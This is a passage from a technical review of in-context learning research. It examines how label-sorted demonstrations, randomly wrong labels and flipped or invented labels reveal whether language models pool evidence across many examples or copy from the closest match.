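Bertsch and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by label and tested a Llama-2 model with a 32,000-token context window on Clinic-150. Grouping hardly affected accuracy in short prompts, because most labels had only one or two examples. It did more harm as prompts grew longer, and with 1,169 demonstrations it lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points.

This model scored 84.4% with that many shuffled demonstrations, so sorting lowered its score to about 59%. The original Llama-2 reached 61% with only 145 shuffled demonstrations. Sorting therefore removed most of the benefit of the longer prompt, even though the prompt still contained every close match.

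Apart from the catch-all label, Clinic-150's labels are about equally common, so a prompt of 1,169 demonstrations has about eight per label. The two orders differ in several ways at once:

| | Shuffled | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels in a window of 50 demonstrations | about 43 | about 7 |
| Demonstrations with the same label as the one before | under 1% | 87% |
| Typical variation between labels in average position, as a share of prompt length | 0.10 | 0.29 |

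These calculations also show why the findings on reshuffling and sorting are compatible. Suppose a model slightly favours later demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, a label usually appears once at most, so its position depends entirely on the shuffle. With eight examples per label, the effects of early and late positions largely cancel out, and a new shuffle changes little. Sorting prevents this cancellation because it places all eight examples either early or late.

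Comparing random orders also can't show whether demonstrations need neighbours with different labels, because nearly every random order of a long prompt provides such neighbours.

### Grouping only three examples per label

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongICLBench*, found large losses in a much shorter prompt. They used TacRED, where the model names the relation between two people or things in a sentence, with three demonstrations for each of 41 relations. They compared a scattered order with one that put the examples of each relation together. The table adds their results for prompts with one example per relation, which can't be grouped. Scores are F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

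| Model | 41 examples, one per label | 123 examples, scattered | 123 examples, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.6 | 81.4 at two per label, 79.6 at three | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29.7 | 38.9 | 35.6 |

Every model in the table except ChatGLM3 performed worse with 123 examples grouped by label than with 41 examples, one per label. Grouping therefore more than cancelled the benefit of the extra examples, making the prompt misleading or harder to use.

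The losses are also surprising because the grouping was mild. A window of 50 demonstrations would contain about 17 labels, compared with about 33 in the scattered order. Bertsch and colleagues found little effect from sorting on Clinic-150 when there were few examples per label, so the losses must depend on the model, the task or both. Results from the 32,000-token Llama-2 don't show which, because it scored almost zero on TacRED in either order.

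Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy for each label against its position in the prompt. Mistral got only the labels near the end right. Its score of 5.1 is roughly what a model would get by answering correctly for two of the 41 labels. The losses of GPT-4-turbo and Gemini did not depend on where a label's examples were. Li and colleagues describe these experiments as a pilot covering one dataset, but drops of 20 points on 500 test questions are too large to be sampling noise.

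As of late 2026, no study appears to have repeated the label-sorting test with hundreds of demonstrations on a newer model. Chung and colleagues used only random orders.

### Better encoding beside different labels

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a demonstration is more useful if the model encodes it in the context of demonstrations with other labels, and that this works only over fairly short distances. Their explanation depends on the distance limit, because with ordinary attention a demonstration near the end of a sorted prompt can still attend to examples of nearly every label. The model would also have to need many different labels nearby, since even in a sorted prompt, where each label runs for about eight examples, there is always a different label within a few places.

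Accuracy fell when Xiao and colleagues clustered demonstrations by word overlap, which provides some support for this. On Banking-77, swapping a tenth of the demonstrations between clusters recovered only about a third of the loss. But clustering made no difference on Clinic-150, where sorting by label did so much harm. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because clusters based on shared words may still mix many labels, and clustering also changes which demonstrations the query can attend to.

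The cleanest test would separate the order in which the model encodes the demonstrations from their order when it processes the query. This is possible with Xiao and colleagues' system, which stores keys and values before assigning their final positions. Researchers could encode a shuffled prompt and sort the stored vectors by label, then encode a sorted prompt and shuffle its vectors. If encoding is the problem, vectors from the sorted prompt should give poor accuracy even after shuffling, and vectors from the shuffled prompt should work well even after sorting. Rearranging stored vectors can itself reduce accuracy, so the comparison should include a shuffled prompt whose vectors are rearranged into another random order.

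Sorting demonstrations by label under block attention would test the claim that distant demonstrations contribute nothing useful to encoding. With blocks of 50 and a mask that includes the first block and the two previous ones, each demonstration in a sorted Clinic-150 prompt could attend to others with only about 20 to 27 labels. If the claim is right, adding the mask should reduce accuracy no more in a sorted prompt than in a shuffled one.

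### A preference for the last labels

Mistral's results on TacRED look like the effect of an extreme bias toward recent labels. A weaker bias could explain some of Llama-2's drop in accuracy on Clinic-150, but the model still got about 59% of queries right, so it can't have been using only the last few labels. The heads that correct for recency in Gao and Gao's models may work when labels are mixed but fail when the last eight are all the same.

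Researchers could test whether recency causes the low accuracy by rotating the label groups, repeatedly moving the last group to the front until every label has been in every position. If it does, accuracy for a label should rise as its group approaches the end. If accuracy is equally low in every position, as it seemed to be for GPT-4-turbo and Gemini, a general preference for recent labels can't be the main cause.

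Individual examples also differ in quality, so researchers should check whether a label's position matters regardless of which examples represent it. *Order Matters* (2025), a study of few-shot prompts, makes this check possible by sorting examples alphabetically by label, then applying the same rearrangement to different sets of examples. If the number of examples per label is the same across sets, each label keeps its positions when the examples change.

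### Runs that invite repetition

In the sorted Clinic-150 prompt, 87% of demonstrations have the same label as the one before. Language models learn to continue patterns in text, and the obvious continuation here is to repeat the last label.

The Bayesian argument that order shouldn't matter assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, and sorted demonstrations plainly aren't. In a sorted prompt, a label never appears again once its run has ended. A model that learned this pattern could reasonably infer that almost every label in the prompt is unlikely for the query. It could therefore combine evidence from the whole prompt and still do badly, because some of that evidence concerns the order.

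Li and colleagues' position analysis doesn't rule out a bias toward the final label in the prompt. Suppose GPT-4-turbo gave that label for a quarter of the queries, whatever their content. Accuracy would fall by a similar proportion for the other 40 labels, so their positions would seem not to matter. Counting how often the wrong answers name the final label would reveal this bias.

Another test is to shuffle the sorted prompt within each window of 50 demonstrations. Each window would still contain about seven labels, and no demonstration would move more than 49 places, but only about one in eight would have the same label as the one before it. If shuffling restored most of the lost accuracy, the runs of identical labels probably caused the loss. If it restored little, the cause would more likely be the small number of labels nearby or the position of each label's group in the prompt.

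### One stretch that the model reads poorly

Some models have trouble using information from the middle of a long prompt. This matters little when the examples are shuffled, because each label has examples in several places, but sorting can put all of a label's examples in the middle.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Bertsch and colleagues note that their models generally do well at retrieving information from the middle of a prompt. In another experiment, they included the test questions, with the correct labels, among the demonstrations. With 250 demonstrations, the 32,000-token Llama-2 answered 98.9% of those questions correctly, averaged over Banking-77 and Clinic-150. This shows good recall of exact matches across a prompt, but the prompt was much shorter than the sorted one, and a paraphrase may be harder to find than an exact copy.

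A direct test of whether the model reads some parts of the prompt poorly would group one label's examples together, leave the rest shuffled, and move the group to different positions. If the model does read some parts poorly, accuracy on queries with that label should fall only when the group is in those parts. The exact-match test could also be run on a sorted prompt. If the model could still copy the label of an identical question but failed on paraphrases, it would still be able to read the examples, and sorting would have to be harming how it generalises from them.

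### Grouping can also help

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, found the opposite effect in a network trained to learn categories from its context. The network classified new items better when all 16 examples of one category came before the 16 of the other than when the two categories were mixed together. Each item had two features with eight possible values, and one feature determined whether the item belonged to category A or B.

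Russin and colleagues attribute this advantage to the training data, which also presented categories in blocks. Language models might likewise do badly on sorted prompts partly because such prompts are unfamiliar. Fine-tuning a model on label-sorted prompts would test this. In a similar test, training with separate blocks showed that unfamiliar masks caused some of the harm from block attention.

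Existing language models also did better with grouped examples on one of Russin and colleagues' tasks. The prompt gave the locations of nine coloured animals on a grid, where the colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. Models were better at locating new combinations when the prompt listed the examples from one row and then those from one column than when it mixed all nine. This order groups examples by a shared feature, not a shared answer, and makes the rule easier to see. So models don't always need a varied mix of neighbours. The most helpful order may depend on whether the task has a simple rule or many labels that the model must tell apart.

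### What sorting rules out

The sorting results count equally against a pure lookup, in which the model stores each demonstration independently and searches by similarity alone, and a simple vote among all the demonstrations. The class account also needs an addition, because its signal for repeated labels can't explain the loss. Labels repeat as often in a sorted prompt as in a shuffled one, and the repeats are much closer together.

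The most likely additional explanation is that the model encodes each demonstration in relation to its neighbours. Recency doesn't explain the losses of GPT-4-turbo and Gemini. Ordering examples by similarity makes little difference to Gemini, which suggests that it can use relevant examples at either end of the prompt. But without a count of answers that repeat the final label, this remains an inference.

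Even if encoding is the whole explanation, the model may not be pooling evidence from the entire prompt to answer. It could use neighbouring demonstrations to learn how a question about a bill's due date differs from one about its balance, store that with each example, and then copy the label of the closest match. The block-attention results on Clinic-150 suggest that the context needed is local. In Xiao and colleagues' test with 1,000 shuffled demonstrations, the mask still let most demonstrations attend to others with roughly 95 to 111 different labels, and performance fell by only 5 points. Sorting let demonstrations attend as widely as before but put few different labels near each one, and performance fell five times as much.

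## What wrong labels in the prompt reveal

Besides sorting the prompt, researchers can give randomly chosen demonstrations wrong labels. How much this lowers accuracy should depend on how many demonstrations the model uses for each answer. If it copies the label of a single demonstration, it also copies any error in that label, but if it combines many demonstrations, the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones.

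Take a task with two labels, and suppose that every demonstration the model consults truly belongs to the query's class. If 30% of the labels are wrong, copying the nearest demonstration gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote of five fails only if at least three of the five labels are wrong:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The same calculation gives these error rates for other cases:

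| Wrong labels | One neighbour | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.3% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% | about 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a model copies the label of one example in the prompt, its error rises in a straight line as the share of wrong labels grows. If it takes a vote over the labels of many examples, the error stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply towards 50%, and both effects grow with the number of labels counted.

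### Estimating the size of the vote

The curve can therefore be used to estimate how many examples a model relies on. If ε is the share of wrong labels, a bell-curve approximation to the vote gives

N_eff ≈ ε(1 − ε) × (z / (0.5 − ε))²

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves the observed error rate in the upper tail. For instance, a model that is wrong 10% of the time when 30% of labels are wrong has a z of 1.28, which gives an N_eff of about 8.6. An exact vote of nine is wrong 9.9% of the time, so the approximation is good.

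It breaks down if one demonstration dominates. In the earlier example, one demonstration had half the weight and the other 999 shared the rest, which gave an N_eff of almost 4. If all 1,000 belonged to the query's class and 30% had wrong labels, the answer would be wrong whenever the heavy demonstration's label was wrong, which would happen 30% of the time. The noise curve would look like that of a model copying one neighbour.

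Tasks with two labels are best for testing whether a model relies on a few demonstrations or many. With 77 labels, random errors rarely produce the same wrong label, so a vote among five demonstrations would fail only about 3% of the time at 30% label noise, making it hard to distinguish from a vote among fifty.

### Models that hardly use the labels

A flat noise curve can also come from a model that ignores the labels and answers from its prior, as many early models seemed to do. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 demonstrations, replacing every label with a random one lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

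Averaging can't explain this, because randomly drawn labels contain no information about which input goes with which label, and even a perfect vote would do no better than chance. The models must already have been able to match inputs to labels. Min and colleagues found that the demonstrations helped by showing the permitted labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. When they used random English words as labels, scores under ordinary prompting were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the correct set.

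These results have limited relevance to many-shot classification. Scores hardly rose after eight demonstrations, even with correct labels, so long prompts would not bring large gains on these tasks. There were also exceptions, such as GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when all the labels were wrong.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) qualified the finding further. It measured how much demonstrations help by teaching a model the permitted labels and their format, and concluded that incorrect labels have little effect on this benefit. That holds for ChatGPT, where the benefit changed by less than 4 points on all eight datasets, but for Mistral it fell by 3 to 10 points on seven of the eight. These differences fit Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning one.

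One remedy is to compare a model's answers with those it gives without demonstrations, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does in a study of consistently reversed labels. A better one is to replace the label names with meaningless symbols, as Pan and colleagues did, before corrupting any of them. In a two-label task, a prompt with half the labels wrong also helps. Any accuracy above chance with that prompt can't come from a vote, and shows how much the prior or an uneven mix of labels contributes.

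### Ten similar demonstrations

Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured a full noise curve, though with real label names. For each query, they retrieved ten similar demonstrations from a training set in which up to half the labels were wrong. These are the accuracies for detecting hateful tweets, with similarity measured by BERT, an older language model:

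| Wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 65.7 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 71.4 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

We can apply the vote calculation by assuming that a failed vote reverses the answer the model would otherwise have given. At 30% noise, Llama-2 then behaves like a vote among about five demonstrations, Mistral like a vote among four or five, and GPT-Neo like a vote among three. At lower noise, the estimates are only about one to three, so no single vote size fits the whole curve. These estimates suggest that the models rely on more than one demonstration but don't make full use of all ten.

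The estimates are too low if the ten demonstrations do not all have the same true label, because a narrow majority is easy to overturn, and too high if the models rely on a prior or a default answer. Llama-2 and Mistral end up near 57%, which seems to be about the score a model would get by always answering "not hateful".

An uneven mix of labels can also make a model falsely appear robust. With another retrieval method, nearly all the demonstrations were non-hateful tweets. Llama-2 scored 59.5% with clean labels and 57.5% when 40% of the labels were wrong. Kang and colleagues attribute both the lower accuracy and the greater robustness to this imbalance.

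### Tasks that the model can't answer without demonstrations

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two tasks on which models do no better than chance without demonstrations, so they can't rely on prior knowledge. In one, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation the examples follow. In the other, it has to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The researchers tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with up to eight demonstrations, exactly one of which was corrupted.

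Corrupting one of eight demonstrations lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across all cases, and by as much as 58 in one, even though the seven correct demonstrations should win an equal vote. The wrong answers mostly followed the corrupted example. On the arithmetic task, when corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer used the corrupted operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. A model that followed one of the eight demonstrations at random would pick the corrupted one 12.5% of the time.

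This is strong evidence against equal pooling in short prompts, but it doesn't support retrieval by similarity, because the weight wasn't concentrated on the examples most like the query. The damage depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, even though all the demonstrations were equally informative. Jiao and colleagues traced part of it to attention heads that favour certain positions, and to later heads that give the corrupted rule too much support. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) also finds that corrupted demonstrations do the most harm near the end of the prompt.

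The opposite result comes from small transformers that researchers trained from scratch. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, gave their models examples of the rule

z = ax + by mod 29

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. The numbers a and b stay the same within a prompt, and the model has to work them out from up to 32 examples. The researchers tested it on pairs of a and b that it had not seen in training.

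The two-layer model mostly looked for an example whose x and y were proportional to the query's. If both are one third of the query's, for instance, it can triple that example's z. For a random query, only about one example in 30 has the right ratio, so even a full prompt contains about one on average, and a wrong label on that example makes the answer wrong. The four-layer model used the same method in short prompts, but with around ten or more examples it learned to combine several. In long prompts, it could tolerate about 40% of the labels being corrupted, while wrong labels easily caused the two-layer model to fail.

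Combining examples can work even when 40% of labels are wrong. Almost any two examples determine the answer, and 36% of pairs have two correct labels and so agree on the right one. The other pairs are spread over 28 wrong answers, so a model that compared many pairs could easily find the right answer. He and colleagues suggest only that the model uses some weighted average of the examples, so it may not work by comparing pairs.

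The experiment shows that a transformer can switch from matching single examples to pooling them as a prompt grows, and that this makes it far more resistant to wrong labels. But the models were trained only on this kind of arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show that language models do the same with text.

### Why a model that pools can still be fragile

Sensitivity to noise doesn't prove that a model relies on a single example, because a few errors can also distort a rule fitted to the whole prompt. A linear function of 20 inputs has 20 unknown slopes, and 20 exact examples are enough to find them all. For a model trained only on exact examples, fitting every example closely is a good strategy, but it leaves the model vulnerable to errors in the prompt.

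This may explain a result in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), where small models predicted the value of a function from 39 examples. Adding random errors to ten of the outputs made the predictions significantly worse, wherever those ten were in the prompt.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained GPT-2-style models on linear functions with 20 inputs and gave them up to 100 examples. The models did better than simple baselines, including nearest neighbours, with several kinds of noise that shift each output somewhat. They did worse than those baselines with "salt and pepper" noise, the type most like a wrong label in classification, which gives some outputs a fixed large error and leaves the others unchanged. Training on noisy examples made the models more robust to large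 errors of the ordinary kind, which supports the idea that they learn from training how much to trust each example.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tested the effect of wrong demonstrations by replacing the outputs of some with outputs from others. Performance was largely unaffected when fewer than about 25% of the demonstrations were wrong, but declined notably above that. The decline was steepest on unfamiliar tasks such as translating English into Bemba or Ewe.

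The flat part of the curve looks like pooling, because a model that copied one demonstration should have started to lose accuracy straight away. However, the pattern across tasks points to the models' prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that models have less prior knowledge of Bemba and Ewe and so depend more on the demonstrations, which implies that models were robust on other tasks partly because they needed the demonstrations less. N_eff can't be estimated from this result, because the study reports it relative to performance without noise and doesn't give the model or number of demonstrations. No cleaner test of random label noise with hundreds of demonstrations appears to have been published by late 2026.

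Machine-labelled demonstrations are a more realistic source of wrong labels. In the same study, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 new examples for each task and kept the half it rated highest. Adding these 1,500 to 385 real Banking-77 examples made the prompt about 80% machine-written, but still raised the model's accuracy from 87.8% to 88.9%. Across five classification datasets, accuracy rose by an average of about two points with the quality filter and one without it.

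In *MAPLE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label real inputs. They began with 20 correctly labelled examples and added 20 to 100 machine-labelled ones. When they chose the additions at random, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on Banking-77 stayed between 75.4% and 77.8%. Choosing examples closely connected to the original 20, and then adapting the selection to each query, raised it from 77.0% to 80.8%. On two reasoning tasks, accuracy fell as they added more examples, which they attribute partly to wrong labels.

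Neither study reports how many of the machine labels were wrong. The vote calculation would not apply anyway, because it assumes independent errors. A model that confuses pending transfers with pending card payments will mislabel many similar questions in the same way, so a larger vote would repeat the mistake. The errors may also match the prior of the model that answers the query, and then they do no visible harm.

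### Corrupting only the closest demonstrations

Randomly placed wrong labels can show whether a model copies the label of the most similar demonstration or combines the labels of many, but they reveal little about which demonstrations it combines. To find that out, researchers would have to put the wrong labels on demonstrations similar to the query in one prompt and on less similar ones in another.

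*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) came closest to this test, using 16 demonstrations. On three sets of reviews, random labels hurt GPT-J's performance much more when the demonstrations were the training examples most like the query than when they were random examples. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues included the query itself among the demonstrations, with a wrong label. GPT-J gave that label 74% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, gave it 82% of the time. They call this the copying effect.

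Both experiments used "channel" scoring, which asks how probable the query's text is after each label, instead of how probable each label is after the query. The model could therefore be copying text that followed a label earlier in the prompt, which is not how it answers an ordinary prompt. In a related test, they took sentences from a large collection of text and gave them random labels. Averaging their results for GPT-J over nine datasets gives:

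| Scoring | Random sentences | Sentences most like the query |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary | 58.3% | 57.9% |

Similar sentences did more harm under channel scoring, but barely more under ordinary scoring. So the evidence that models copy from close matches is weaker for normal use than the main results suggest.

The comparison also changed all the demonstrations at once. A more precise test would keep the same demonstrations and change only a few labels. In a Banking-77 prompt of 1,000 demonstrations, about 13 share the query's label. Researchers could give wrong labels to the five of these closest to the query, then restore them and mislabel five that are farther away. About eight correct examples of the label would remain each time. If the model relies on retrieval, performance should drop a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. If the class account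 or an equal vote is right, performance should drop equally in both.

No study up to late 2026 appears to have run this test, with either short or long prompts. The test would need meaningless label names to remove the prior. It would also need a version that corrupts five random members of the class, because the most distant members may be atypical.

Exact copies of the query should be left out too, because a model can evidently repeat a copy's label even when it is wrong. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small models memorised the wrong labels in their prompts and still classified new inputs correctly, even when 40% of the labels were wrong.

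## Learning flipped and invented labels from many examples

Random wrong labels blur the pattern in a prompt. Researchers can instead replace the usual pattern with a different one that holds throughout. Flipped labels exchange the usual labels, and invented labels are words with no connection to the task:

| Labels | "The plot made no sense" | "A delightful film" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | negative | positive |
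| Flipped | positive | negative |
| Invented | foo | bar |

Novel functions go further, because they follow a rule that the model is unlikely to have met in training.

A model that answers from its prior will fail on all of these prompts, so success shows that it used the demonstrations. If the model pools evidence across demonstrations, it should need many of them to overturn a strong prior, whereas if it retrieves similar ones, a single close match to copy from should be enough.

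### Model size and flipped labels

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave five families of models 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave the usual label for 90.3% of queries when no labels were flipped and 22.5% when all of them were, so it gave the flipped label about 77% of the time. Google's PaLM models did so at most 69% of the time. Small models mostly gave the usual labels, and Lu and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned in training.

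That conclusion depends partly on how Lu and colleagues define "large". The biggest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. They count it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, so size can't be the whole explanation.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) dispute the claim about small models. They tested LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, and tracked the probability of each label as well as the final answer. By this more sensitive measure, small models also changed their predictions in response to flipped labels.

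*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters can't learn flipped labels, but its main evidence is faulty. It reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because an answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given eight flipped demonstrations, chose the flipped label for 52.6% of SST-2 reviews, so it may have partly learned the new labels or been guessing. On AG News, which has four labels, it chose the usual label 43.9% of the time, the flipped one 20.8%, and some other label about 35%. There, the eight demonstrations seem to have weakened the model's preference for the usual labels without teaching it the new ones.

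The cleanest comparison of sizes comes from Gao and Gao, who tested four Qwen3 models on twelve demonstrations of familiar distinctions, such as animals and food. They ran each prompt once with the usual labels and once with them exchanged. Half the sum of the two margins is the part of the answer that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. In nats:

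| Parameters | Margin, usual labels | Margin, flipped labels | Follows demonstrations | Follows word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

As models get larger, their response to word meaning grows, but their response to the demonstrations grows faster. The largest model's margin corresponds to odds of about 2.9 to 1 in favour of the flipped label. The combined effect of heads that work against word meaning also rose with model size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats, but this is only a correlation across four models. Every prompt had twelve demonstrations, so the comparison across sizes shows that demonstrations have more influence in larger models, but not how many of them contribute.

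### A prior that persists

Kossen and colleagues added demonstrations until they filled each model's context window. Models learned to give flipped labels more often than chance, but they remained much less certain than with the usual labels, and their certainty levelled off. For Llama-2-70B, flipping the labels raised the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by 0.17 on SST-2 and by 1.00 on AG News. The labels "A" and "B" were harder to learn than the usual labels but easier than flipped ones, and it made no difference which of the two stood for "positive".

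Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can't fully overcome preferences from training. This is a problem for the Bayesian version of pooling, in which consistent evidence eventually outweighs any prior that isn't absolute. Gao and Gao's work suggests a possible mechanism. If each reading head gives a fixed total of attention to the matching demonstrations, the part of the margin that depends on the demonstrations will stop growing once the prompt has enough of them. The part that depends on word meaning will remain, so the flipped-label margin will level off too. However, these 2023 models had short context windows, in which a very slow rise could look like a plateau.

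Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped when the prompt had few demonstrations, but made no difference once it had enough. The remaining difficulty may therefore be applying the new labels rather than recognizing that they have changed.

Kossen and colleagues also switched between usual and flipped labels within a prompt. Some prompts had all the usual labels first, some had all the flipped ones first, and others alternated. After a prompt had shown equal numbers of each, the models favoured whichever labelling came last. If the models weighted all examples equally, or relied only on the most similar one, the order would not matter.

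### What training contributes

Instruction tuning has mixed effects. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never followed flipped labels more often than chance, but the 8-billion-parameter version scored 9.6 points higher than the original on invented labels. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that later training multiplied both parts of the margin by about 2.5, leaving their ratio almost unchanged.

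Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained instruction-tuned PaLM models to rely more on demonstrations. They removed the instructions from 22 classification datasets and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that a model could learn each task only from the examples. On new datasets with four demonstrations per class, this raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 34.0 for the 540-billion-parameter one, even though the training included no flipped labels. The models had started far below chance, so their average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing.

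Invented labels also require a model to learn which answers are allowed. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations labelled at random with five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. Liu argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, because random nonsense should be uninformative. But eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the next label will also be nonsense, even if they don't indicate which one. Unless researchers restrict the output to valid labels, part of the improvement with invented labels can therefore come from learning which answers are allowed.

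### Models that can't look back

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention. They carry a fixed-size summary forward through the prompt, so they can't look up a particular demonstration when the query arrives. If they learned flipped labels as well as transformers do, that lookup would be unnecessary for the task.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared two Mamba models, three transformers and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 4 to 32 demonstrations. Every model did better on flipped labels with demonstrations than without them, and models with attention improved most as demonstrations were added.

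This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Without demonstrations, a model that knows the task gives the usual labels, so it scores below chance on flipped ones. Its score can rise towards chance just because it becomes unsure. This might explain why Mamba2 and one of the hybrids appeared to gain from flipped demonstrations, though they gained little or nothing from correctly labelled ones. Learning without attention also doesn't have to mean pooling the examples, since a summary of 32 short ones could preserve some of them separately.

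### How many demonstrations should overturn a prior?

Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% to the usual labelling and 5% to the flipped one. The log-odds in favour of the usual labelling are

log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

Suppose a model initially gives the usual labelling a 95% probability, and each flipped demonstration lowers the log-odds of that labelling by 0.05. The usual and flipped labellings are then about equally likely after 59 demonstrations, and the flipped one reaches 95% after 118. Because each demonstration has little effect, a model that worked this way would need most of the prompt to learn the flipped labels.

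These totals assume no diminishing returns, which corresponds to an α of 0 in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. If the first demonstration is still worth 0.05, higher values of α raise the totals sharply:

| α | Demonstrations for even odds | Demonstrations for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 118 |
| 0.25 | about 230 | about 580 |
| 0.5 | about 3,500 | about 13,900 |

If α is 0.5, the model would still give the usual labelling a probability of about 91% after 150 demonstrations. It would seem unable to learn flipped labels, even though it would be combining evidence from every demonstration.

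But 0.05 is a very small amount of evidence. If a model can tell positive from negative reviews 90% of the time, an ideal Bayesian learner would get an average of

(0.9 − 0.1) × log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.76

from each flipped demonstration, and would typically overturn the 95% prior after two. A model that needed 59 would be using less than 3% of the evidence. A slow switch to flipped labels therefore counts against efficient pooling, even if the model eventually succeeds.

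### Prompts with more than a hundred demonstrations

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested flipped labels on Navigate, a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With flipped labels, the correct answer becomes "no" when the steps do lead back. Gemma-2 27B struggled severely when it was given up to 150 examples only in the prompt, and did significantly better after fine-tuning on them.

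The model probably didn't fail for lack of evidence. If a model could solve 80% of these problems, each flipped example would provide an average of 0.83 nats of evidence for the flipped rule, and about 17 examples would overcome a one-in-a-million prior. Copying labels from similar examples wouldn't help much, because one extra step can change the answer to an otherwise identical problem. The model has to solve the problem and then reverse its answer, and this rule applies to every example in the prompt. Its failure is therefore evidence against general rule learning, at least in this model and on this task.

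Bigelow and colleagues had more success with sentences from financial news, for which they rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the new labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a personality. Their formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.96, but for the same reason as in their main experiments, this fit provides little evidence about longer prompts.

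They took the task from a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues. Liu cites that study as showing that many-shot prompts can overcome biases from training, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples.

### Copying produces a rising curve too

When all the labels are flipped, the closest demonstration has a flipped label too. A model that copies that label will give the flipped answer without learning anything from the rest of the prompt. Longer prompts tend to contain closer matches, so this model will also follow the flip more often as demonstrations are added.

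Suppose there are 92 equally common kinds of sentence. The copying model gives the flipped label if the prompt contains a sentence of the same kind as the query, and otherwise gives it 5% of the time. This table compares it with the pooling model above, with α at 0:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 10 | 30 | 59 | 118 | 236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers, pooling | 5% | 8% | 19% | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
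| Flipped answers, copying | 5% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 74% | 93% |

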